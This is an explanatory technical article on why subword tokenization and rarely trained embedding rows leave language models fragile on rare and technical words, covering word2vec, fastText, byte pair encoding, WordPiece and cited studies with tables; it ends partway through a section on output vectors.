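# Why pretrained subword embeddings leave language models fragile on rare words and technical vocabulary

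## Word vectors, subwords and the problem of unknown words

A natural-language-understanding model takes in text and returns a judgement about its meaning, such as whether one sentence follows from another, whether a review is favourable, or which words in a clinical note name a drug. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined a varied set of such tasks into one benchmark, on the view that a useful system must handle more than one task or genre. Later that year, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presented the Google model that became the usual example of a natural-language-understanding model. BERT is an encoder, which means it turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) but does not write text. A thin extra layer then converts the vectors into a label or picks out a stretch of a passage as the answer to a question. Both encoders and the generative models behind chatbots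 start by cutting text into pieces and looking up a vector for each piece, and much of the trouble with rare and technical words starts in those two steps.

### From text to vectors

The pieces are called tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word (a subword), a single character or a byte, the small unit in which computers store text. A program called the tokenizer cuts the text and replaces each token with a number, its position in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The same text can reasonably be cut in different ways. *Between words and characters*, a survey by Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues (2021), gives the example of "don't", which could stay whole or become "do" and "n't". The survey also describes how the meaning of "token" has changed. Tokens used to approximate words, but in current systems they need not match any linguistic unit. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries. According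 to *To See the Unseen* (2026), the vocabulary of Gemma 3, a more recent family of Google models, has 262,144.

A position in a list carries no meaning. Entry 4,017 has nothing in particular to do with entry 4,018, and Mikolov and Corrado (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, observed that many language systems of the time worked with bare indices like these and so had no notion of similarity between words. The remedy is to learn a vector for every entry. This vector is the token's embedding. The model stores the embeddings in a table $E$ with one row per vocabulary entry and $d$ columns, so that $E \in \mathbb{R}^{|\mathcal{V}| \times d}$, where $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the size of the vocabulary. For a token with index $x$, the lookup is

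$$h^{(0)} = E[x],$$

which just means "take row $x$". BERT adds two further vectors to the row, one for the token's position in the text and one for which of two input sentences it belongs to. In the smaller version of BERT $d$ is 768, so the table accounts for about 23 million of the model's 110 million learned numbers.

A token's row in the embedding table is the same in every sentence. "Cold" has one embedding for both the weather and the illness. The layers above the table mix in information from the surrounding tokens to compute a new vector at each position, called the contextual representation, and the two uses of "cold" can differ only in these later vectors. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIDE* that this design uses the token's index exactly once, to look up its row, and that no later layer has access to the index. If the row is poor, the rest of the network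 has to compensate using context.

### Learning a vector from a word's neighbours

The rows come from training, and training relies on an idea that the linguist Zellig Harris put forward in 1954, the distributional hypothesis: words that keep similar company tend to have similar meanings. The best-known implementation is word2vec. In the version that Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, refined, each word has a vector of its own, and the program works through a training text of $T$ words, using the vector of each word $w_t$ to predict the words up to $c$ places away on either side. If $N(t)$ is the set of those neighbouring positions, the program adjusts the vectors to make this average as large as possible:

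$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\ \sum_{i \in N(t)} \log p(w_i \mid w_t).$$

Each prediction slightly adjusts the vector of $w_t$ to make its actual neighbours more probable. "Ibuprofen" and "naproxen" both appear near "dose", "tablet" and "pain", so their vectors receive similar adjustments and end up close together. The vectors can also be arranged so regularly that subtracting "Spain" from "Madrid" and adding "France" gives a vector whose nearest word is "Paris".

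BERT learns its table of token vectors along with the rest of the network, by hiding 15% of the tokens and predicting them from the others, but a token's vector still depends on the contexts in which it appeared during training.

A word that appears only a few times in training therefore has its vector updated only a few times, and a word that never appears has no vector. Mikolov and colleagues dropped every word that occurred fewer than five times in a billion words of news, which left a vocabulary of 692,000 words. Even much larger vocabularies lack many of the words in specialised text. *CARD-660* (Pilehvar, Kartsaklis and colleagues, 2018) presents a test built around 660 rare words from biomedical text, social media, online glossaries and other sources. A published word2vec table with 3 million entries lacked 48% of the words in the test.

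Herbelot and Baroni (2017), in *High-risk learning*, measured how poor a word's vector is when word2vec has seen the word only once. They took words such as "insulin", for which word2vec had already learned a good vector from Wikipedia, and set that vector aside. They then gave each word a new random vector and let word2vec learn again from a single sentence, the opening definition of the word's Wikipedia article. When they ranked all 259,376 vectors in the table by closeness to the new one, the median rank of the original vector was 111,012. Chance alone would give a rank of about 130,000, so learning from one definition had barely improved the random vector.

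The definition held plenty of information about insulin, but ordinary training could not extract it from one exposure because it moves a vector in small steps to avoid overshooting. When Herbelot and Baroni added up the vectors of the other content words in the same definition, the true vector rose to 861st. A modified word2vec that started from this sum and took much larger steps brought it to 623rd. Definitions are the easy case, however. With six everyday sentences about an invented concept, the correlation with human similarity judgements was 0.25 for plain word2vec and 0.41 for the sum, and the modified version did no better than the sum.

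### One symbol for every unknown word

Models built on whole words needed a vector for words missing from their vocabulary. They usually had a single extra entry for this, UNK, short for "unknown". Developers replaced the rare words in the training text with UNK, and the model learned one vector for it. Any unlisted word then received that vector, whether it was a mineral, a surname or a misspelling. *Generalizing Word Embeddings using Bag of Subwords* (Zhao, Mudgal and Liang, 2018) points out that any model that uses these vectors has no access to anything that distinguishes these words.

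*Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Sutskever and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of a translation with unknown words. The English sentence is about the ecotax portico in Pont-de-Buis, a French town, which came down on a Thursday morning. The French output begins "Le unk de unk à unk". It keeps the grammar and the day of the week but omits what came down and where. With a list of 40,000 French words, the test sentences contained on average 1.33 unknown words each. Luong and colleagues trained the system to record which English word each UNK stood for, then looked that word up in a dictionary or copied it across unchanged. This added up to 2.8 points of BLEU, a standard score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation.

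Mielke and colleagues list further objections to UNK. It is useless in text that a model writes, and it discards new words that are often central to a passage's meaning. In languages with rich inflection, so many word forms are rare that discarding them is not feasible. UNK did have one advantage, which was that anyone who inspected the input could see and count the missing words.

### Building a vector out of letters

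Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, offered a way to give unlisted words vectors of their own. Their system, fastText, keeps word2vec's training but breaks each word into character n-grams, which are overlapping runs of $n$ letters. If $\mathcal{G}_w$ is the set of n-grams in word $w$, and $\mathbf{z}_g$ is the learned vector of n-gram $g$, the word's vector is the sum

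$$\mathbf{v}_w = \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}_w} \mathbf{z}_g.$$

*Subword Embedding*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, lists the pieces of "where" for $n = 3$. With angle brackets marking the ends of the word, they are `<wh`, `whe`, `her`, `ere` and `re>`, plus the whole word `<where>`. The brackets distinguish the `her` inside "where" from the word "her", which is `<her>`. In practice fastText uses all lengths from three to six. Training on one word updates the vectors of all its pieces, which also benefits other words that share them. A word that never occurred in training has no whole-word vector, but most of its other pieces usually do have vectors, and fastText adds those up.

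As one would expect, this helped with rare words. Agreement with human similarity ratings (a correlation times 100) rose from 43 to 47 on a set of rare English words, but fell from 72 to 71 on common ones. Trained on 1% of Wikipedia, fastText reached 45 on the rare words, ahead of one of the word2vec methods trained on all of it. Bojanowski and colleagues also give hand-picked examples of nearest neighbours. For "dendritic", fastText returns "dendrite" and "dendrites", while word2vec returns "epithelial" and "p53", a protein. The word2vec answers are from the right field, but fastText finds words from the same family, which can be recognised by their spelling.

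Spelling is a weaker guide to meaning for harder words. On CARD-660, where human raters agree with one another at about 89, fastText had a vector for all but 3% of the words and scored 19.0. GloVe, a whole-word table that lacked 29% of them, scored 33.0. The two were trained on different text, which could explain some of the difference, but Pilehvar and colleagues also tried filling the gaps in the same GloVe table. Mimick, a network that predicts a word's vector from its spelling, filled every gap, and the score fell from 33.0 to 23.9, although a second measure, based only on rank order, rose from 27.3 to 29.5. A method based on WordNet, a dictionary-like database of word relations, left 21% of the words without a vector but raised the two scores to 39.5 and 33.8. A vector built from spelling may carry almost no information about a word's meaning. Pilehvar and colleagues point to words like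 "galaxy", which has no meaningful parts, and "honeymoon", whose parts mislead.

### Why language models adopted subwords

fastText accepts new words as input, but, as Mielke and colleagues note, it offers a model no way to write one. Nor can one fix the number of n-grams in advance. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, solved both problems with a fixed list of pieces of varying length, chosen by frequency with a compression method called byte pair encoding. Common words stay whole and the rest come apart. Their German training text contained 1.75 million distinct words. A list of 63,000 pieces covered it, made the text only about 12% longer, and left no unknown tokens in the test set.

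The assumption behind this was that most rare words are transparent, meaning that someone who knows the parts can work out the whole. Sennrich and colleagues checked 100 rare German words and found 56 compounds, 21 names, and a few loanwords and words with regular endings. They then compared ways of handling such words when translating from English. The figures below combine precision and recall on individual words, on a scale of 0 to 100. "Rare" means outside the 50,000 most frequent words, and "unseen" means absent from the training text.

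| Treatment of unlisted words | German, rare | German, unseen | Russian, rare | Russian, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNK alone | 20.4 | 0.0 | 25.2 | 0.0 |
| UNK, then dictionary or copying | 36.8 | 36.8 | 26.5 | 6.6 |
| Subwords | 41.8 | 33.6 | 29.7 | 18.3 |

Copying works better than subwords on unseen German words because so many of them are names, which are spelled alike in English and German. Russian uses a different alphabet, so copying fails and subwords do far better.

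BERT uses WordPiece, a close relative of this method. *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022) gives the example of "lossless", which BERT receives as "loss" and "less", with the second marked as continuing a word. A vocabulary built from characters can still lack a character that appears in the input. *RoBERTa* (2019), a retrained BERT, solved this by building its 50,000 subwords from bytes, as an earlier OpenAI model had done. All digital text consists of the same 256 possible bytes, so no input can be unknown. The RoBERTa team chose the byte version even though it did slightly worse on some tasks in early tests. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) points out that a byte-based model falls back on single bytes throughout for writing systems its vocabulary does not cover.

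Every string now had an encoding, so unknown words no longer left a visible gap in the input, and the problem seemed solved.

### Splitting, under-training and missing knowledge

Subword systems could still mistranslate words they had not learned, as one of Sennrich and colleagues' own examples shows. Their systems had not learned the English word "asinine", which translates into German as "dumm". One of them split it into "as", "in" and "ine" and produced "Asinin-Situation", a plausible-looking German compound that means nothing. An older system would have printed UNK or copied the English word.

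Discussions of rare words often conflate three causes of fragility. The first is that the tokenizer splits a rare word into common pieces that carry little of its meaning. When "asinine" is split into pieces that include "as" and "in", the vectors for those two pieces are extremely well trained but contain no information about foolishness. "Lossless" survives splitting fairly well because "loss" and "less" together convey its meaning.

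Under-training is a different problem, and it can affect tokens that are never split. Some vocabulary entries rarely occur in the training text, so their vectors stay close to their random starting values. Byte pair encoding creates such entries as a by-product. To build "safeguard", it may first create "safeguar", and every "safeguar" in the training text then becomes part of the longer entry. *MinGram* (2026) counted how often the entries of one such vocabulary occurred in a corpus of roughly seven billion tokens, and found "Entreprene" 16 times and "practition" 24 times. *To See the Unseen* examined four sizes of Gemma 3, which has 99 entries that its developers deliberately left unused. In all four, the vectors of these entries resemble one another more than those of ordinary entries do, which makes them harder for the model to tell apart.

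Missing knowledge also causes failures on rare words. Suppose a drug goes on sale after the training text was collected, under a name that splits into sensible, familiar pieces. Even if the vectors for those pieces are excellent, the model has no information about the dose, and a better tokenizer or embedding would not help, because the training text never mentioned the drug.

All three get worse as a word gets rarer, which makes them hard to separate. A rarer term is more likely to be split into pieces, any token of its own has had less training, and there is less text about it to learn from. Any of the three could therefore explain why models do badly on rare terms. Separating them requires an experiment that changes one and holds the others fixed, and Sennrich and colleagues ran something close to it. They trained two systems on the same sentences. One kept the 500,000 most frequent words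 whole, the other only the 50,000 most frequent, and both split all other words into pairs of letters. Between those two ranks, where a word's count in the training text falls from 60 to 2, the system with whole words got steadily worse, then recovered at the point where it too switched to pieces. The other system held up better over the same range. Because both were trained on the same text, missing knowledge cannot explain the difference, and splitting, if anything, helped. The likely cause is therefore undertrained whole-word entries, at least for words a system has to produce, which is what this test measured.

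## How tokenizers split technical terms and what the splitting costs

Byte pair encoding, the compression method that Sennrich and colleagues turned into a tokenizer, builds its vocabulary by repeatedly counting how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a text and joining the most common pair into a new token. The calculation does not use the meaning of the text, which explains most of the odd splits in technical terms.

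### Byte pair encoding on four words

Sennrich and colleagues give a toy corpus in which "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The program starts from single characters and puts a marker at the end of each word, for which an underscore stands below. At this point the corpus takes up 95 tokens. The letter "e" comes right before "s" nine times, six of them in "newest" and three in "widest". Two other pairs are equally common, and the program settles ties by taking the pair it came across first. It therefore adds "es" to the vocabulary and rewrites both words with it. The first ten rounds go like this:

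| Round | Pair | Occurrences | New token | Tokens left in corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es | 86 |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est | 77 |
| 3 | est + _ | 9 | est_ | 68 |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo | 61 |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low | 54 |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne | 48 |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new | 42 |
| 8 | new + est_ | 6 | newest_ | 36 |
| 9 | low + _ | 5 | low_ | 31 |
| 10 | w + i | 3 | wi | 28 |

Each merge shortens the corpus by the number of times the pair occurred. Merging the most common pair is therefore always the best next step for compression, as *Objective vs. Search* (Yavuz, Meister and Pimentel, 2026) proves. The developer chooses only the number of merges. Here, 11 starting symbols and 10 merges give a vocabulary of 21.

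To encode a new word, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Lowest" is not in the corpus, but rounds 1 to 3 build "est_" and rounds 4 and 5 build "low", so the tokenizer splits the word into "low" and "est_", as a linguist would. The same first three merges turn "nest" into "n" and "est_", giving it the superlative ending of "newest" and "widest", because the counts used to learn the merges don't distinguish the two cases.

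### WordPiece and the unigram method

WordPiece, which BERT uses, also merges pairs, but it divides the count of each pair by the counts of its two parts. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, write the score of a pair $(a, b)$ as

$$\frac{\#(a,b)}{\#(a)\,\#(b)}.$$

In the toy corpus, "i" and "d" occur three times each and always together, which gives them a score of 3/(3 × 3), or 0.33. WordPiece would merge them first because that is the highest score, while byte pair encoding has still not joined them after ten rounds. The two methods also differ in how they encode words. BERT's tokenizer ignores the order of the merges and uses a longest-match-first rule (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020, *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*). It cuts off the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning of the word, then repeats this on the rest. *Tokenization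 as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) calls this rule greedy. The tokenizer never revises an earlier match, so a long match at the start can leave an awkward remainder.

The unigram method works in the opposite direction. It starts with far too many candidate tokens and repeatedly deletes those that it can best do without. To judge this, it gives each token a probability equal to its share of all tokens in the corpus, and multiplies these to get the probability of a split:

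$$p(s_1, \dots, s_k) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{n_{s_i}}{N},$$

where $n_{s_i}$ is the count of token $s_i$ and $N$ the total. It encodes a word with the most probable split. Yavuz and colleagues trained language models with byte pair encoding, the unigram method and two hybrids. In most settings the models predicted text better when the tokenizer had built its vocabulary upwards by merging, but on a test of grammar no method came out consistently ahead. All of these methods work from counts of character strings.

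### How technical terms come apart

Medical vocabulary shows the effect clearly because doctors and researchers build much of it from Greek and Latin parts with fixed meanings. "Nephr-" refers to the kidney, "-pathy" to disease and "-ectomy" to surgical removal. *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Sun and Su, 2023) compares BERT's splits with those of PubMedBERT, a similar encoder whose vocabulary comes from biomedical text.

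| Term | Meaningful parts | BERT | PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| nephropathy | nephr-o-pathy | ne-ph-rop-athy | nephropathy |
| nephrectomy | nephr-ectomy | ne-ph-re-ct-omy | nephrectomy |
| nephroblastoma | nephr-o-blastoma | ne-ph-ro-bla-sto-ma | nephr-oblastoma |
| nephrocalcinosis | nephr-o-calcin-osis | ne-ph-ro-cal-cino-sis | nephr-ocalcin-osis |

The longest entry in BERT's vocabulary that matches the start of these words is "ne", so the tokenizer splits that off first. The "r" of "nephr" then ends up in "rop", "re" or "ro", and none of the four terms contains a token that stands for the kidney. PubMedBERT keeps the two more common terms whole, which gives each its own vector. But "nephropathy" and "nephrectomy" then share no token, so the model has to learn from their contexts that both concern the same organ.

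Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues also scored both tokenizers on about 4,000 biomedical words with known meaningful parts. On a scale of 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall, BERT's tokenizer scored 16.2 and PubMedBERT's 19.2. The measure penalizes PubMedBERT heavily because it counts a word left whole as badly cut, but many of the tokenizer's actual cuts are also poor. It splits "neuroprotectant" into "neuroprot" and "ectant" because the longest match ends partway through "protect". It splits "onconeural" into "onc", "oneu" and "ral" because its vocabulary lacks "onco", the part that refers to cancer.

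Generative models have the same problem. Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) report in *Broken Words, Broken Performance* that the tokenizer for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, splits "antibiotics" into "ant", "ib", "iot" and "ics". Mistral 7B's tokenizer keeps "Hollywood" as a single token but splits "hollywood" into "hol", "ly" and "wood", so capitalization alone can change the split.

Researchers usually summarize this splitting by the average number of tokens per word, called fertility or the fragmentation rate. For the four kidney terms it is 5.25 with BERT's tokenizer and 1.75 with PubMedBERT's. Haslett and Cai (2025), in *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?*, ran fairly common words from 41 languages through the tokenizers of GPT-2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. About a third of the English words needed more than one token, as did most words in each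 of the other 40 languages. Fertility is easy to compute, but it doesn't show where words are split. Mistral's tokenizer splits "genders" into "g" and "enders", which counts as two tokens, just as "gender" and "s" would.

The pieces do carry some meaning. Haslett and Cai drew 100,000 pairs of words that share a token, in each language and for each tokenizer, and measured how close the words were in meaning. These pairs were closer than random pairs and pairs that share a string of letters of the same length. A string often becomes frequent because it is a root or an ending, so frequency tracks meaning to some extent. However, the sample left out very rare words, for which a model depends most on the pieces.

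### Evidence that split words fare worse

A bad-looking split need not lead to a bad answer. Pawar and colleagues looked for a connection by giving every input text a penalty for its split words and checking whether models got the heavily penalised texts wrong more often. They tried four penalties. Three depend only on the vectors of the pieces: how unusual they are, how close they lie to the vectors of unused tokens, and how far apart neighbouring pieces lie. The fourth also depends on context. For a word $w$ that the tokenizer cuts into tokens $t_1, \dots, t_k$, it is

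$$\mathrm{CP}(w) = \frac{\lambda_w}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \bigl(1 - P(t_i \mid \text{preceding text})\bigr),$$

where $P$ is the model's own probability for the piece, and $\lambda_w$ is 2 for common nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs and 1 for other words. A word that stays whole has no penalty. "Antibiotics" therefore costs less in a sentence that has already mentioned bacteria.

The tests covered four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters (learned numbers) and seven tasks, including entailment, geography questions, finding names in text, school mathematics and writing code. In 17 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the contextual penalty was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones, at the 5% level. A simple count of split words gave a significant result in 12 combinations, whereas chance alone would produce one or two.

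These are counts of significant tests, so they do not measure how many wrong answers splitting causes. The results are also uneven. In the entailment and geography tasks, the texts that Meta's Llama 3 8B got right had more split words than those it got wrong. A bigger difficulty is that the contextual penalty is high whenever the model assigns a low probability to the pieces of a word, and this happens with an unfamiliar word however the tokenizer splits it. All four models gave the wrong country for the Raysko Praskalo waterfall, which is in Bulgaria and whose name all four tokenizers split. All four correctly placed Helsinki in Finland, although Phi received the name in three pieces and Mistral in four. The obvious explanation is that the models' training data contained a great deal about Helsinki and very little about the waterfall. Pawar and colleagues call bad tokenization "a weak cause"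 of errors and claim only a correlation.

In an earlier study of encoders, *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024) tried to control for word frequency. They collected pairs of English words in which the tokenizer splits neither word, one word or both. They took each word's contextual representation from ten sentences, averaging over its pieces if the tokenizer split it. They then compared the similarity of the two words' vectors with the distance between the words in WordNet. The table gives the rank correlations (times 100) for BERT, using only words from a limited range of frequencies.

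| Kind of word | Neither split | One split | Both split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns with one meaning | 52 | 47 | 44 |
| Verbs with one meaning | 53 | 39 | 42 |
| Nouns with several meanings | 39 | 45 | 41 |
| Verbs with several meanings | 46 | 39 | 39 |

Splitting is associated with worse vectors in three of the four rows, but for BERT the drop is statistically significant only for nouns with one meaning, which are probably the closest match to technical terms. Frequency is also only partly controlled. Even within the limited range, these nouns were about four times as common in pairs where neither noun was split as in pairs where both were. More pieces did not always mean worse results. When BERT's tokenizer split both nouns in a pair, the correlation was 49 for pairs with many pieces and 37 for pairs with few.

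Garí Soler and colleagues also found that two split words get a higher similarity on average than two whole words, even though the pairs are no closer in meaning. This matters for anyone who uses these vectors to search or match terms, because a similarity that indicates a match between whole words may be ordinary between split ones. In a second test, a simple classifier used BERT's vectors to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, with a threshold learned from whole words. Among 97 pairs in which the word was split both times and the meanings differed, it labelled only 18 as different.

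Neither study can fully separate the effect of the split from the effect of the word's rarity. Lesci and colleagues found a way to do so. Byte pair encoding produces a ranked list of merges, which the developer cuts off at some round number, say 32,000. Strings just before and just after the cut-off should be similar in frequency and in everything else, except that the model receives the first group whole and the second in pieces. If the model's average probability for a string jumps at the cut-off, the split must be responsible. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

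In a model with 57 million parameters, strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with an estimated −10.60 if they had no token of their own. The difference of 2.88 means that a string is about 17 times as probable when it has its own token. The factor was about 2.7 in a model with 850 million parameters and similar at 340 million, so the gain from size may level off. In the small model, the gap shrank early in training and then grew.

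This is the clearest evidence that splitting has an effect of its own, although the models are tiny by current standards and the experiment measured only the probability a model assigns to a string, not how it interprets the string. The result also seems to contradict the translation experiment by Sennrich and colleagues, in which rare words were translated better when split. The difference is probably due to how much training each word received. The whole words that were translated badly had occurred 60 times or fewer, whereas a string ranked near 32,000th in a large corpus is far more common. Giving a word its own token seems to help only if that token appears often enough in training.

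### How well models cope with unusual splits

There is also good evidence that models can handle splits other than the one they trained on. A tokenizer always cuts a given text the same way, called its canonical tokenization, but the vocabulary usually allows many others. "Cat" could be one token, "c" and "at", or three separate letters. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three models with such alternative splits on 20 benchmarks, mostly in English. They either cut the canonical tokens further at random or split the text into single characters. The models were instruction-tuned, meaning that after their main training they had learned from examples of requests and good responses.

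*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports similar tests on six tasks in 27 languages. The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept.

| Study | Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
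| Zheng and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Gemma 3 12B | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Qwen3 8B | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | 59.0% |

A model can keep nine tenths of its score when an exam question is split into single letters, even though it was rarely trained on text in that form. In both studies, the losses generally grew as the pieces got smaller. The extra length of the text is not the main reason, since most of the loss remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used only alternative splits with nearly the same number of tokens as the canonical one. In English, questions whose normal tokenization had more tokens per word were also more likely to be answered wrongly when the split changed.

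Extra training on varied splits raised the model's accuracy but did not reduce the proportion it lost to random splits. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 30 copies of each of about 1,100 English science questions, most of them split in different ways. Its accuracy on the multilingual version of the test rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with canonical splits and from 71.8% to 74.8% with random ones, but the share of its score that it lost to random splits stayed at about 8.6%.

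Zheng and colleagues asked two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one before instruction tuning and one after, to repeat a word that had been split in an unusual way, correcting any typos. Both got more than 90% right. The models were then shown such a word next to a misspelt word in its canonical split, and asked which contained the mistake. They scored 48% and 56%, close to guessing. So the models can recover the word, but they treat the unusual split much like a spelling mistake. Before instruction tuning, models also tended to continue text split in unusual ways with misspellings of their own, whereas after tuning they answered in normal English.

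Sometimes an unusual split even improves accuracy. Llama's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Grouping them from the right, as people do with commas, raised the model's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

### Why familiar words are the wrong test

Suppose an experimenter takes a benchmark question containing "hospital", which the model normally receives as one token, and splits the word into "hos", "pit" and "al". The model has learned what "hospital" means from a vast number of sentences. The test measures whether it can retrieve that meaning from the unusual pieces. It usually can, through a process in the early layers that a later section describes.

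The case of "nephrocalcinosis" is different because its canonical split is already fine. BERT always receives the word as the same six pieces and had only those pieces to learn it from. If BERT has seen them together only a handful of times, it may have no well-formed representation of the word to recover. A high score for recovering "hospital" is therefore no evidence of how well the model learned "nephrocalcinosis". The scoring method further obscures the problem because it compares each model with its own normal performance. If a model already fails a question about a rare disease with the canonical split, a new split can't lower its score on that question.

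A more suitable experiment changes the split before training, so that the model learns rare words in a different form. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues did this by training two encoders on the same four billion words of biomedical text. One used PubMedBERT's tokenizer, and the other, BioVocabBERT, used a tokenizer designed to split words into meaningful parts. The new tokenizer scored 48.5 for its splits, against 19.2 for PubMedBERT's, but the two encoders performed almost equally well. In finding disease names in one collection of abstracts, the encoder with PubMedBERT's tokenizer scored 87.1 and BioVocabBERT scored 86.7. In finding chemical names, they scored 93.0 and 93.4. BioVocabBERT's largest gain, from 69.5 to 71.5, came in finding gene names after only 500 training examples. In matching terms to entries in a medical database, it was slightly behind on two of the four test sets and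 about level on the others.

Better splits made little difference for the terms in those tests. But Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues point out that such collections lean towards frequent terms, so they ran a further test on words grouped by how often they occurred in the training text. The two encoders did about equally well on the rarer words. However, the test hid each word and asked the encoder to predict it from the rest of the sentence. The encoders never had to read the rare words, so the result doesn't show whether the split affects how well they do so.

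## Why rarely seen tokens end up with poor vectors

A technical term that the tokenizer keeps whole avoids the problem of bad splits, but the model must then process it starting from a single row of the embedding table. Some rows get far more training than others.

### How often an input vector changes

A language model trains on text in batches. After each batch, the training program computes a gradient, which gives the direction to move each learned number to increase the prediction error, and shifts the numbers slightly the opposite way. A token's input embedding affects the error only if the token occurs in the batch, so the gradient for an absent token's input embedding is exactly zero.

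Suppose token $v$ makes up a fraction $f_v$ of the training text, and each batch contains $B$ sequences of $T$ tokens. If we treat the $BT$ positions as independent draws, the probability that $v$ turns up somewhere in the batch is $1-(1-f_v)^{BT}$. Over $\tau$ steps, the expected number of updates to its row is

$$\mathbb{E}[N_v] = \tau\left(1-(1-f_v)^{BT}\right) \approx \tau \, f_v \, B \, T,$$

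where the approximation holds for rare tokens. Jaiswal and colleagues derive a bound on the training signal in the same way. If the squared length of the gradient never exceeds $G^2$ in one step, its expected total is at most $\tau f_v B T G^2$. Training for longer gives a rare token more updates, but its share of the signal stays the same.

Their worked example has 200 billion training tokens in batches of 8 × 2,048. It gives about 1,660 updates for the rarest tokens and about 1.66 billion for the most common, a ratio of one to a million. But the larger figure counts occurrences, not updates. At 16,384 tokens per batch, 200 billion tokens make only about 12.2 million steps, and a token's vector changes at most once per step. A token that makes up 0.8% of the text occurs about 136 times in a typical batch, and all of those occurrences go into one update. The ratio of updates is therefore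 about 1 to 7,400, although each update to the common token draws on far more contexts.

The frequencies are also rough. Jaiswal and colleagues took them from WikiText-103, about 120 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, and applied them to a much larger training text. A token that occurs once in 120 million could easily be several times rarer or more common elsewhere. One of their examples of a rare token is "toujours", the French for "always", which would presumably be common in a corpus with much French. The example also leaves out nearly half the vocabulary, because 62,687 of the tokenizer's 128,256 entries never occur in WikiText-103.

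It is also unclear how many updates a vector needs. The bound assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models train with Adam, which takes relatively large steps for parameters whose gradients are usually small or absent. Jaiswal and colleagues found some indirect evidence of a problem. In a one-billion-parameter model, the average embedding length rose steadily from rare tokens to common ones. During training, the rare tokens' vectors shrank while those of common tokens kept growing. This is consistent with rare tokens getting too little training signal, but a short vector can still point in a useful direction.

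### The output side

A generative model needs vectors for its vocabulary at the other end as well. To predict the next token, it compares the contextual representation $h$ at the current position with an output vector $w_v$ for every entry in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_v = \frac{\exp(h \cdot w_v)}{\sum_u \exp(h \cdot w_u)}.$$

The training error is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the token that really came next, called the target. Written out, this is $-h \cdot w_y + \log \sum_u \exp(h \cdot w_u)$. Differentiating with respect to $w_v$ gives $p_v h$ from the second term, and $-h$ from the first if $v$ is the target:

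$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_v} = \left(p_v - \mathbf{1}[v = y]\right) h.$$

Training moves $w_v$ against this gradient. When $v$ is the target, its output vector moves towards $h$. At every other position, it moves away from $h$ in proportion to $p_v$. So output vectors, unlike input vectors, change at every step, and almost all of the changes to a rare token's vector move it away from contexts where the token is not the target.

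Each push is tiny, and the pushes and pulls roughly cancel once the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. At the start of training, they are far from balanced. An untrained model with 128,256 vocabulary entries gives each one a probability of about 0.0000078, roughly 900 times the frequency of a token that occurs once in 120 million. Until that probability falls, the pushes on such a token outweigh the pulls by about the same factor. The pushes also point in nearly the same direction for every rare token, away from the average context.

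Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, connected these pushes with representation degeneration, in which a trained language model's vectors tend to crowd into a narrow cone, so that even unrelated tokens look similar. They trained a six-layer model on WikiText-103 and divided its vocabulary into frequent (30%), medium (50%) and rare (20%) tokens. Early in training, the rare tokens' vectors drifted away from the rest, and the other groups then began to degenerate as well.

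To measure the crowding, they used

$$I(W) = \frac{\min_a Z(a)}{\max_a Z(a)}, \qquad Z(a) = \sum_i \exp(w_i \cdot a),$$

where $a$ runs over the main directions of the table. The value is close to 1 if the vectors spread evenly and falls towards 0 as they crowd together. They then switched off parts of the rare tokens' training. The table also gives perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

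| Training of the rare tokens' vectors | Spread, all tokens | Perplexity, frequent tokens | Perplexity, rare tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.293 | 16.58 | 814 |
| None, vectors stay at their starting values | 0.739 | 16.48 | 3,018 |
| No pushes from contexts where another rare token comes next | 0.317 | 16.61 | 645 |

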